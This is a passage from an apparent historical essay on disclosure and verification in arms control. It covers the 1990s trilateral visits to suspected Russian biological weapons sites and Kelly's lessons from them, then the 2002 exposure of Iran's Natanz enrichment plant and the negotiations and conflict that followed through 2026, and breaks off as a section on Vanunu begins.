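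The three governments then negotiated rules for the other visits. By 12 May 1993 a working group had agreed on how to protect commercial information. The rules required the host to brief the visitors and provide staff who were allowed to discuss past work, but limited the recording and sampling that the Statement had promised. They introduced "managed access", under which a host can shield sensitive parts of a site but is expected to address the visitors' concerns in some other way. Visitors had to give 24 hours' notice, though transport difficulties sometimes led them to give more, usually by announcing a Monday visit on the preceding Friday.

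| Date | Sites | Visitors |
|---|---|---|
| November 1992 | Institute of Ultrapure Preparations, St Petersburg | American and British observers at the Russian inquiry |
| September or October 1993 | Veterinary virology institute, Pokrov; chemical plant, Berdsk | American and British team |
| January 1994 | Chemical plant, Omutninsk; microbiology institute, Obolensk | American and British team |
| February 1994 | Two Pfizer sites, at Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut; Plum Island Animal Disease Center, New York | Russian team |
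| March 1994 | Evans Medical, Liverpool | Russian team |

The 1993 date is uncertain because two good sources disagree. Kelly, who was there, gives October, but Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, gave September in an answer in the British parliament in April 1994 (Hansard, 1994). They agree on the number of Russian sites.

At Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the visitors found signs of weapons work since 1975. They saw hardened buildings for large-scale production, chambers for testing aerosols and space for lines to fill weapons. Some laboratories had stricter containment than their current work needed. Shortly before a summit between Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton, the team went back to Obolensk, which it had first seen in 1991, to look for evidence of dismantling.

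The two sides argued about what counted as one site. The visits came in rounds of four, and the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visitors. The Russians defined a site by its legal ownership and offered access to a neighbouring organisation only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. They also denied that the Pokrov plant was connected with its associated research institute. The visitors had been promised access to any non-military site at any time, but these limits left them with a few buildings per trip.

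The visits to America caused a different dispute, over commercial secrets. At Vigo, a former wartime plant for producing anthrax and filling weapons, the Russians found dilapidated equipment from the 1940s. Pfizer, the drug company that owned the site, was so worried about its secrets there and at Groton that it admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. The visits probably did the company little commercial harm, in Kelly's view, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. He thought the industry's hostility contributed to America's rejection in 2001 of a protocol for verifying compliance with the BWC.

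Evans Medical coped much better. The Russians suspected it of making anthrax, but it had only packaged an anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. Foreign Office and Ministry of Defence officials helped the company prepare, and it had little difficulty showing the visitors what they asked to see.

The three governments kept the results to themselves. The visiting teams reported to Washington and London without giving their Russian hosts a copy, and the reports were still classified when Kelly wrote in 2002. In April 1994 a British defence minister told a member of parliament, in a reply printed in Hansard (1994), that the agreement allowed the governments to exchange information only in confidence. The existence of the Soviet programme became public in 1992, but the evidence about what remained of it stayed secret. Legislators and other BWC members therefore had little basis for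 pressing Russia to do more.

### How the talks lapsed

Officials from the three countries met in London from 26 to 28 April 1994. They discussed "Rules of the Road" for future visits, which would limit each visit to two days, require agreement on its objectives and exclude parts of a geographical location. The Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own former weapons programmes, but the Russians gave no account of theirs.

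At the next meeting, in Moscow on 11 and 12 October 1994, the Russians described their past programme, but their account fell well short of what the other two sides expected. The three sides also discussed how to define a military biological facility and whether visits could cover sites that a government operated abroad, which mattered because the Soviet Union had built part of its system in other republics. When the chief diplomats met again in London in October 1995, they only added sites that had been active before 1975 to the list of unresolved issues.

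No American or British team had entered a Russian military biological site under the agreement, and none of the other plans for the working groups had been carried out. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher. Christopher never replied, and the process ended.

Russia's refusal to open its military sites was the main obstacle, but the other governments had also lost interest. Kelly blamed a lack of collective resolve and said the talks competed with other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed. Bush and Thatcher had kept quiet in 1990 out of concern for good relations, and the same concern later led governments to let the matter drop.

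### Kelly's lessons for verification

Kelly drew eight lessons from the experience. He took part in the visits, and his account is the fullest published description of them. He had headed microbiology at Porton Down, Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, and was advising the British government when he wrote the chapter.

Kelly put reciprocity first. Gorbachev had originally invited the Americans and British without conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet officials expected to make return visits. Kelly thought reciprocity helped persuade institute directors to open secret laboratories to foreigners and kept the process going, but it also drew attention away from Russia and allowed Moscow to make accusations of its own. He believed tougher bargaining might have prevented reciprocity. This may be optimistic, because London and Washington needed Russian consent for every visit.

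He also wanted a full account of past work at the outset, because without one the visitors had to rely on intelligence to judge what their hosts told them. A government could give this account in private to keep dangerous technical details from spreading. He considered the UN declaration form far too thin for this.

Clear technical aims were also important, but they were hard to set for buildings that could serve either medicine or war. Some institutes, including Obolensk, had turned to civilian work because they had run out of money, so conversion was poor evidence of a decision to disarm. Many senior directors had kept their posts, which made Kelly doubt Moscow's commitment.

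Short notice worked badly. The Russian state institutes were clearly ready for their visitors, while the private American companies were taken by surprise and reacted accordingly. Managed access failed because it depends on close cooperation, and a host who abuses the arrangement creates new suspicion. The teams had no more than 15 members, including interpreters and support staff. Kelly thought this was enough for a first look but too few for a proper follow-up, which would also have needed a wider range of experts.

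Kelly's most awkward lesson was that when a host gives an incomplete account, inspectors interpret what they see in the light of other intelligence. Western specialists working from the same visits had come to disagree widely about whether the Russian programme was active, dormant or beyond revival. Kelly believed that the visits had confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites he described, but conceded that they had produced no "smoking gun".

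Russian obstruction is weaker evidence of a continuing weapons programme than it looks, because a government may hide things for other reasons. In 2002 Kelly compared Russia with Iraq, called it "remotely possible" that both had ended their programmes, and argued that their incomplete cooperation justified continued distrust. After the invasion of Iraq the following year, American-led search teams found no active germ weapons programme there.

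### When Alibek arrived

Kelly also stressed the value of defectors and named two. The second was Kanatjan Alibekov, who shortened his name to Ken Alibek in America. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he says he was first deputy chief of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992. Writers often credit him and Pasechnik for the Western effort to shut down the programme. NTI, for example, lists his defection among three events that were the basis for the American and British demand that Moscow dismantle it.

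The dates do not support this view. CISSM (2013) dates Alibek's defection to "fall 1992". His memoir gives only the year he resigned and fled with his family, and CBS News reports that he flew to the United States from Kazakhstan. Kelly says he had arrived by the time of the trilateral visits to Russia. If "fall" includes early September, he might have reached America a few days before the Moscow meeting. If it begins with the equinox, he came after the Statement was public. In either case, Yeltsin had made his admission about five months earlier, and the August protest had already gone to Moscow. Debriefers would have had almost no time to learn anything from Alibek that could shape the text.

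The source of the "further defector information" behind the August protest is unclear. It might have been Pasechnik, who knew the St Petersburg institute best, but he had been away for nearly three years and could hardly have described its current work. A more recent defector is a likelier source, perhaps one whom Kelly chose not to count or name. Alibek could also have supplied it if he was in contact with the Americans before he left, but the published accounts do not describe such contact.

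Alibek did have time to influence later events. The Independent reports that he spent a year with CIA debriefers, which would have lasted until about the time of the visits to Pokrov and Berdsk. Kelly called his information of considerable value. Alibek had a wider view of Biopreparat than Pasechnik. He had also accompanied the Soviet side during the 1991 visits, so he could confirm that his colleagues had deceived their guests. According to NTI, he told the Americans that Russia was continuing parts of the programme. He also wrote a classified study for the US government. Bill Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons programme who debriefed him for the CIA, told CBS News that their first conversation "scared the hell out of me".

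His evidence helped the visitors choose their questions, but it did not enable them to make Russia open a military site. Western governments knew much more about the programme in 1994 than in 1990, but their access to its military core had not improved.

*Biohazard* appeared three years after Primakov's unanswered letter, too late to affect the negotiations, but it did affect what the public knew. Alibek wrote that he had given American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of the programme and that most of it had never been made public. Issues in Science and Technology likewise credits the defections of 1989 and 1992 with revealing the programme's full scale. Alibek already had an audience in Congress when the book came out. The Los Angeles Times (2007) describes him as one of the most important voices in American decisions to spend billions of dollars on defence against anthrax,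 smallpox and other germs.

Some of Alibek's claims deserve caution. His book's subtitle calls him "the man who ran" the world's largest covert biological weapons programme, but he was the deputy head of its civilian side. He also claimed that the Red Army accidentally infected its own soldiers with tularemia, a bacterial disease, while using it against German troops at Stalingrad in 1942. Outside experts have challenged this, according to NTI, and Alibek was born years after the battle. The Los Angeles Times reported that he also said Soviet specialists had gone to Iraq and North Korea, and that both countries might have obtained smallpox. The newspaper observed that his "dire pronouncements" helped establish his standing in Washington, so he had an interest in making them.

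Alibek is a much better witness to what he did himself. His description of Biopreparat agrees with Pasechnik's in its main points, and Kelly found it useful in the field. His accounts of wartime history and other countries' arsenals were second-hand and need support from other sources.

### What remained unresolved

The Trilateral Statement left Russia's military laboratories closed and the record of the Soviet programme incomplete. Russia has since backed away from its admission. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), which covered Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's newly published history of the programme, reported that Moscow was officially denying Soviet-era production of biological weapons at the time. The US State Department says that Russian law now makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme, which would also deter anyone from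 following Pasechnik and Alibek's example.

American governments have continued to accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. Arms Control Today (2005) reported a State Department finding that Russia "continues to maintain an offensive" programme. The department's 2025 report reaches the same conclusion and asserts that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. It cites the continuing renovation of a Defence Ministry institute at Sergiyev Posad, the former Zagorsk, which once developed viruses as weapons. Russia has never listed its Defence Ministry sites in its annual BWC declarations. Washington imposed new sanctions in 2024, but the department reported no discussions with Russia on the subject that year.

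Independent specialists are less certain. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas's summary of their book, calls the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" and says it remains possible that Russia has kept parts of an offensive programme. The public evidence fits their wording better than the State Department's. A renovated laboratory could be used for defence or attack, and Washington has not published whatever intelligence makes it so confident.

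Russia denies the charge and makes similar ones. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of its Security Council, accused the United States of violating the BWC through more than 300 medical laboratories around the world. He offered no documentary proof, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). Later that year, Kommersant reported in *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* that Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, had complained that Washington and Kyiv had not answered Russia's questions about laboratories in Ukraine. In November 2022 the UN Security Council had rejected a Russian proposal for an inquiry into those laboratories.

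New allegations about Russia have come from journalists and from Ukraine, which is at war with it. *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets*, an investigation by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, linked a closed laboratory on an island north-west of Moscow to the Sergiyev Posad institute. The laboratory's head used to work at the institute, according to Libertatea's *Insula secretă din Rusia unde ar putea fi ascunse secrete*, a Romanian summary of the investigation. On 21 August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that the laboratory experimented with dangerous pathogens for the Russian armed forces. Leitenberg told the investigators that the timing of the laboratory's expansion and its choice of staff suggested military work might be growing under civilian cover, but that an island would also be a sensible place to contain an accident.

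In October 2026 the State Department officially asked Moscow for information about a reported plague scare (Knox, 2026, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*). Two days after Knox's report, Euronews' *Death in Russian lab raises questions over bioweapon research* (2026) linked a laboratory death to concerns about work on the plague pathogen. Washington had asked Moscow similar questions about the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, and it still has no right under the BWC to send inspectors to check Moscow's reply.

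## Making public what governments already knew: Natanz and the talks with Iran

Pasechnik told his secret to one government, which shared it with an ally and otherwise kept it quiet. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group instead held a press conference about two nuclear sites that Iran had never announced. Fourteen months later three European foreign ministers were in Tehran negotiating about one of them, Natanz. American officials had almost certainly known of Natanz before the press conference, so any effect the disclosure had on American officials came mostly from its being public.

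### The press conference

The group was the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), the political wing of the People's Mojahedin Organisation, or MEK. Reporters had good reason to want a second source. The MEK had fought Iran's clerical government since the early 1980s. In 2002 it kept an armed force in Iraq, hosted by Saddam Hussein, and the United States listed it as a terrorist organisation.

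On 14 August Alireza Jafarzadeh, the group's representative in Washington, gave them many details to check. His prepared text, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002), placed the first site beside the old road from Kashan to Natanz in central Iran, 40 kilometres south-east of Kashan. He said the authorities were passing it off as a project to hold back the desert. He named two construction firms that had started work two years earlier and would finish the buildings within three months. Technicians would then install the equipment. He also gave the Tehran address of Kala-Electric, a front company that handled the project's business, and described a quarrel between Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation and the Kashan governor's office, which could not find out what was going on in its own district.

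The second site was on a river bank near Arak. He said the Atomic Energy Organisation had been building a heavy water plant there since 1996, using another front company as cover. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such reactors are good at producing plutonium, one of the two materials used in bombs.

Most of this proved correct. When the head of the IAEA visited in February 2003, Iran showed him a nearly complete pilot plant at Natanz and a much larger one under construction, and confirmed the heavy water plant at Arak, as the IAEA (2003) reported that June. Jafarzadeh also said that at its current pace Iran could test a nuclear weapon within several years, but more than twenty years later it had still not done so. He said "with certainty" that Iran led its region in making and storing biological weapons, which no outside inspector has confirmed.

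The most important mistake was about the purpose of Natanz. Jafarzadeh's text did not explain what the site was for. According to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), a news report from the following day, NCRI officials had described a nuclear fuel production plant and a research laboratory. In December the group issued a fuller version, the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), in which it said that Iran had built Natanz to produce nuclear fuel and supply reactors.

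A fuel fabrication plant turns uranium into pellets and rods and cannot make bomb material, but an enrichment plant can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, from the 0.7 per cent found in nature to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations, or to about 90 per cent for a weapon. The phrase "production of nuclear fuel" could include enrichment, but the group did not mention enrichment at Natanz, or centrifuges, in either text. Its own December details should have raised the question of enrichment, because putting two halls of 2.5 hectares each 8 metres underground, under 2.5 metres of concrete, is a lot of protection for a fuel factory.

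### Photographs from a commercial satellite

The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a small Washington research group that studies nuclear programmes, looked for the sites. In a text that Iran Watch republished, it said it used the NCRI's "crude geographical information" to search the archive of Digital Globe, a company that sold satellite pictures. It found an image of Natanz taken on 16 September 2002.

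On 12 December the Institute for Science and International Security (2002) published pictures of both sites, and CNN reported them the same day. The analysts could recognise Arak as a heavy water plant from the photograph, but for Natanz they also relied on "other sources". They thought Natanz was most likely a gas centrifuge plant and unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant, and they saw no sign that it was operating. A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas very fast, so that the heavier atoms drift to the wall and the gas near the centre becomes richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them.

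The next morning Corey Hinderstein of ISIS appeared on CNN's *Is Iran Getting Ready to Build Nuclear Weapons?* (2002) to discuss the pictures. The NCRI had revealed the site, but the public learned from independent analysts four months later that it was an enrichment plant. Later accounts often credit the NCRI with both discoveries. ISIS said that some of its sources were confidential. If they were officials who had seen the intelligence, part of what governments knew reached the public through a research group.

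The US government also spoke more openly about the plants in December than it had in August. On the day of the August press conference, State Department spokesman Philip Reeker said he could not comment because the accusations involved intelligence matters, according to Arms Control Today. In December, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, his colleague Richard Boucher said the pictures "reinforce our already grave concern" and argued that Iran had no economic need for the plants because it burned off more natural gas every year than its planned reactors could replace.

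### What Washington had known

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, collected the evidence of earlier American knowledge in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006). His main source is Mark Hibbs's report of 23 December 2002 in the trade newsletter *Nuclear Fuel*. Western officials told Hibbs that for about a year American analysts had been growing more certain that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak, relying on detailed satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. About six months before the article, the United States had given the IAEA a limited amount of this material, including the sites' exact coordinates, and the agency had assigned a few staff to compare it with commercial satellite photographs. In October the Americans also briefed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, exporting countries that coordinate controls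 on nuclear sales.

Six months before late December is June, about two months before the press conference. "About six months" leaves some room for error, and Hibbs did not name his officials, but Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, confirmed the timing to the Associated Press that December. His confirmation is stronger evidence than an American official's would be, because it exposed his own agency to questions about what it had done all summer.

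American intelligence officials later made the same claim. George Tenet, the CIA director, said in February 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to suppose Iran's programme had surprised his analysts. In May 2005 Newsweek cited current and former officials as saying that policymakers had received all the MEK's major revelations in classified form, from other sources, before the group announced them. People in Tenet's position have an interest in denying that an exile group beat them to a secret, but their account agrees with Hibbs's, which he published before they had come under much criticism on this point.

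Lewis offered a possible explanation of how the Americans knew. Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* reported that American intelligence had recruited Urs Tinner, a member of the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology, and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. If that is right, Washington had a strong reason to stay silent, because a public accusation could have endangered an active source. Telling the IAEA in confidence was the middle course that Carnegie and Carson describe.

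In February 2003, Reuters (2003) still reported that the IAEA had been unaware of the two sites when the NCRI named them. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier briefing, unless the agency had coordinates but did not yet know what was there. ElBaradei's confirmation makes it more likely that the briefing took place.

### Where the exiles got their information

There are three accounts of the NCRI's source, none proven. The group says its research committee worked with the MEK's organisation inside Iran, and Al Bawaba reported that the group cited people within the Iranian government. Lewis thought that someone leaked the American findings to the group at about the time Washington told the IAEA, and that the group then got the details wrong. *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?*, the Christian Science Monitor's history of warnings about Iran, says it is "widely believed" that Israeli intelligence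 supplied the evidence.

The contents of the disclosure are mixed evidence about its source. People in Kashan might well have heard about the governor's quarrel with the Atomic Energy Organisation. No satellite could have seen it, but an intelligence service with agents in Iran could also have learned of it. A leak straight from the American file fits less well, because American analysts already suspected enrichment and the IAEA had exact coordinates, whereas the NCRI gave an imprecise location and the wrong purpose. A careful leaker might, however, have deliberately obscured both details.

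Natanz is a fair test of what publicity can do only if no informed government arranged the disclosure, and that remains unknown.

### What Iran had to declare, and when

Iran had joined the NPT, but the treaty does not prohibit enrichment, and Iran's safeguards agreement did not oblige it to announce a construction site. Iran had accepted a rule that it had to give the IAEA a plant's design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material entered the building. This rule is Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, the technical annex to a safeguards agreement. In 1992 the agency's Board of Governors asked members to accept a stricter version, modified Code 3.1, and report new plants before construction. Many agreed, but Iran had refused, as the Institute for Science and International Security noted.

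Keeping Natanz secret was therefore not in itself a breach. The Carnegie Endowment (2003), a Washington think tank, concluded that Iran had not violated any NPT commitment by failing to disclose the plant immediately, if it was telling the truth when it said it had put no nuclear material through the machines there.

Even so, Iran was close to its deadline. It told the IAEA that single-machine tests at the pilot plant would begin in June 2003, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003). If those tests were to use uranium, the 180-day rule required Iran to hand over the design by about December 2002. The NCRI may therefore have exposed the plant only about four months before Iran had to declare it. Nobody can know whether Iran would have done so, but it had spent two years hiding the plant behind a desert project, which gives some reason to doubt it.

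Iran had broken its safeguards agreement in other ways. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Failed to Comply With Nuclear NPT, IAEA Reports* reprinted ElBaradei's June 2003 finding that Iran had failed to declare uranium it imported in 1991, how it had processed and used that uranium, and the facilities where it did so. In October 2003 Iran admitted that between 1999 and 2002 it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, the company Jafarzadeh had called Kala-Electric. The company turned out to be one of his most valuable details, because the tests there broke the agreement and the building work at Natanz did not.

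During ElBaradei's visit in February 2003, Iran agreed to the stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, and the dispute about dates seemed to be over. In 2007 Iran announced that it was going back to the old version. The IAEA replied that a government could not do this on its own. Resolution 1929 ordered Iran in 2010 to apply modified Code 3.1, and the UN Security Council (2013) still listed this among Iran's obligations.

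### How publicity kept the inquiry going

Published accounts do not describe the IAEA questioning Iran about the sites before August 2002. In September, at the agency's annual conference, ElBaradei asked Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation, whether Iran was building the underground plant and the heavy water plant that the press had reported. Aghazadeh talked about Iran's plans to produce its own fuel and agreed to a visit later that year.

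This exchange is the clearest link between the press conference and the inspections. ElBaradei had the American coordinates, but the press reports let him raise Natanz without revealing that Washington had told him. They also made it harder for either man to drop the subject. Once Natanz was public knowledge, the agency's 35-member board would expect an answer, and journalists would notice if Iran failed to give one.

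Iran postponed the visit, then cancelled it in December, the week ElBaradei was due to arrive. Within days, television broadcast the satellite pictures. On 9 February 2003 President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the Natanz enrichment plant in a long televised speech and also listed uranium mines and conversion plants, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. ElBaradei arrived on 21 February. By then Iran had installed more than 100 centrifuges in the pilot plant and planned to have about 1,000 by the end of the year. It intended the larger plant to hold over 50,000. Arms Control Today estimated that the larger plant could make enough material for about 25 bombs a year if Iran used it for weapons.

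A quiet inquiry might have got as far as the first visit, since the IAEA had coordinates and commercial satellite images, and the American government wanted results. But Iran put off one visit even after the story became public, and delay would have been easier without public attention. On this evidence, publicity probably made the inquiry faster and more thorough, though it did not start it.

Publicity also gave Iran a warning. Iran refused to let inspectors take samples at the Kalaye workshop until August 2003, and by then it had refitted the building. The samples still contained traces of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the traces came from contaminated imported parts, and the IAEA later found that most of the evidence supported this explanation.

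### From Tehran to Paris and back

The IAEA's questions led to negotiations because they came with a deadline. On 12 September 2003 the agency's board gave Iran until the end of October to account for its past work, and called on it to suspend enrichment. The United States wanted the board to report Iran to the Security Council, which could impose sanctions. Britain, France and Germany preferred to negotiate first.

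On 21 October 2003 the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany, Jack Straw, Dominique de Villepin and Joschka Fischer, went to Tehran and agreed a joint declaration with the Iranians. Iran promised to answer the IAEA's questions in full, to sign the Additional Protocol and to follow it before parliament ratified it. It also promised to suspend all uranium enrichment and reprocessing (the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel). The Europeans recognised Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and said it could expect easier access to modern technology once doubts about its nuclear programme were resolved. Iran signed the Protocol in December.

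The two sides soon disagreed about what "suspend" meant. Iran went on making centrifuge parts, arguing that this was not enrichment, and in June 2004 the board criticised its cooperation. A second agreement, reached in Paris in November 2004, settled the question by listing the activities it covered. These included making, importing, installing and testing centrifuges and their components, and converting uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. In return the Europeans accepted that the suspension was voluntary and that Iran had no legal duty to maintain it.

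The Paris agreement also began talks on a permanent settlement, in which Iran would give "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans thought the only reliable guarantee was for Iran to give up enrichment, while the Iranians thought inspectors could monitor continued enrichment. The wording of the agreement allowed both sides to sign without settling this central disagreement.

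Iran restarted conversion at Isfahan in August 2005, a few days after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner, succeeded Khatami, and it rejected a long-term European offer. In September the IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. In January 2006 Iranian technicians removed the agency's seals at Natanz. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite Photo Shows Activity at Iran Nuclear Plant* reported that an image from 2 January showed seven buildings that had appeared there within the past year, so construction had continued while the centrifuges were idle. On 4 February the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and resumed enrichment, and in December the Council imposed its first sanctions.

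One Iranian official claimed that the talks had served Tehran well. In remarks published in English by MEMRI, a group that translates Middle Eastern media, he said that "thanks to our dealings with Europe" Iran had won two years in which to finish the Isfahan conversion plant and much of Natanz. He added that Washington had stopped blocking Iran's application to join the World Trade Organisation. Iran's negotiators were then under attack at home for conceding too much, so he had a motive to present the suspension as a clever delay, but his account of the building work matches the satellite images.

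The talks produced a pause in enrichment, wider inspections for about two years, and an admission of undeclared work. They did not settle whether Iran could enrich uranium, the question that the exposure of Natanz had raised.

### The invasion of Iraq

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, between ElBaradei's visit and the Tehran declaration, and overthrew its government in three weeks on the strength of claims about secret weapons that proved false. Iran's leaders had reason to fear that their country, Iraq's neighbour, would be next. President Bush had already grouped Iran with Iraq and North Korea in his "axis of evil" speech of January 2002. Al Bawaba reported that on the day of the NCRI's press conference, an Iranian government spokesman said American statesmen were wise enough not to think of attacking his country.

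The invasion of Iraq cannot explain Iran's first concessions, because they came before it. Aghazadeh agreed to a visit in September 2002, Khatami acknowledged Natanz on 9 February 2003, and Iran accepted the earlier reporting rule during ElBaradei's visit, about a month before the war. American troops were gathering in the Gulf by then, so fear of war may have helped, but Iran was also answering questions that the NCRI and the satellite pictures had made unavoidable.

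The war better explains Iran's much larger concessions in October. Some former American officials also recall an Iranian proposal for wide-ranging talks that reached Washington through the Swiss ambassador in the spring of 2003, although others doubt that Iran's leaders had approved it. The war also fits Iran's later conduct, since Iran became less cooperative by 2005, when American forces were struggling with an insurgency in Iraq and an attack on Iran looked less likely. Ahmadinejad's election could equally explain the harder line that year, though Iran decided to restart conversion before he took office.

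Iraq certainly influenced the Europeans. France and Germany had opposed the invasion and Britain had joined it, but all three wanted to show that they could deal with a suspected weapons programme without another war. They also had something to offer, since the European Union had opened negotiations on a trade agreement with Iran in December 2002. Europe and Iran were therefore already talking before the nuclear dispute came to dominate their talks.

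The best direct judgement of Iran's motives comes from the American intelligence agencies. In an estimate published in December 2007, they concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted a secret nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They attributed the halt, the suspension of enrichment and the signing of the Additional Protocol mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after Iran's undeclared nuclear work was exposed. The agencies were judging Iranian decisions from outside, and the pressure they cited could include fear of an invasion. But they credited exposure even though the president they served had invaded Iraq and would have gained if they had credited the war.

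The two explanations can be combined. Fear of the United States gave Iran a reason to make concessions in 2003, and the exposure of Natanz determined what they were about. Without that exposure, Washington might have pressed Iran over terrorism or Iraq instead, and the IAEA would have had fewer grounds for its demands. If the United States had not invaded Iraq, the IAEA board's deadline and the threat of sanctions might still have led Iran to negotiate, but it would probably have conceded less.

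### The 2015 deal and the stolen archive

The dispute continued for another decade, and a further revelation influenced it. Iran had been building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. In September 2009 it reported the plant to the IAEA, apparently because it realised that the American, British and French governments knew about it. Their leaders announced the plant's existence a few days later. Iran met the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany in Geneva the next week, but the talks led to no lasting agreement.

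A deal came only in July 2015. By then sanctions had cut deeply into Iran's oil income, American and Iranian officials had held secret talks in Oman, and Iranians had elected Hassan Rouhani, their chief negotiator from 2003 to 2005, as president. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent, to run only about 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and to apply the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. The NCRI's press conference thirteen years earlier was too long ago to count as a cause, though the agreement was largely about the plant the NCRI had named.

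In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large archive of papers and discs about Iran's earlier weapons research. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented some of it on television on 30 April and argued that the deal was based on Iranian lies. On 8 May President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal.

Israel published this secret to end an agreement, whereas the earlier disclosures had come before one. The archive probably did not change Trump's decision. He had called the deal a disaster for years, and in January he had threatened to leave it by mid-May. The archive's broad outline was already known, since the IAEA had concluded in 2015 that Iran ran a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003. Some opponents of the deal did not need evidence of cheating. At a hearing in the US House of Representatives (2017) the previous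 October, one acknowledged that the IAEA and the other powers still considered Iran compliant, but argued that its missile programme was reason enough to reject the deal.

The archive had more effect on the inspectors. The IAEA used it, along with other information, to question Iran about several undeclared sites, and found traces of processed uranium at some of them. Iran never explained the traces to the agency's satisfaction. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in almost twenty years. Israel attacked Iran the next day, though it had prepared the operation long before the vote.

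### Natanz at the end of 2026

American and Israeli strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, including those at Natanz (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters, 2026). Natanz came under fire again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any of the damaged plants since June 2025.

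The agency's inspectors have not been inside to check. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, they visited only the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr. The agency estimates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. Iran has not said what became of it. With further enrichment, that amount could supply up to ten nuclear weapons.

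On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access until the war ended for good and the other side met Iran's conditions. He suggested that the IAEA wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. Four days later, at the board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

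Negotiations between Iran and the United States have started and stopped throughout the year. In June Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the next round would aim at a final nuclear agreement (AFP, *Iran-US Final Nuclear Deal Talks Likely To Begin On Friday*, 2026). By September the two governments had not talked for months. They then exchanged messages through mediators at the UN General Assembly in New York (CNA, *First US-Iran talks in months raise hopes for progress despite no concessions*, 2026). On 3 November Araghchi called the indirect talks "very intensive" (Xinhua, *Iranian FM says indirect talks with Washington 'very intensive'*, 2026).

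On 29 November he said there was nothing new worth mentioning. According to ANI's *Araghchi Stresses Iran Two-Day Proposal Still on the Table for US*, Iran was offering to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, within 48 hours if Washington met its demands, including an end to the American naval blockade, relief from sanctions and a formal declaration that the war was over. Talks on a final agreement would follow.

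Inspectors are also still looking for another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the day of the board's vote, and the IAEA was due to visit on 13 June, the day the attacks began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reported in November that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

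## Exposure that brought no talks: Vanunu and Israel's bomb

Iran had to answer questions about Natanz because it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1986, sixteen years before the Natanz press conference, a newspaper published much more detail about a bomb factory in Israel, which had never joined the treaty. Most governments hardly reacted. The only negotiation that can be linked to the story was between Israel and Norway, over heavy water that Norway had sold in 1959.

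### Sixty photographs from Machon 2

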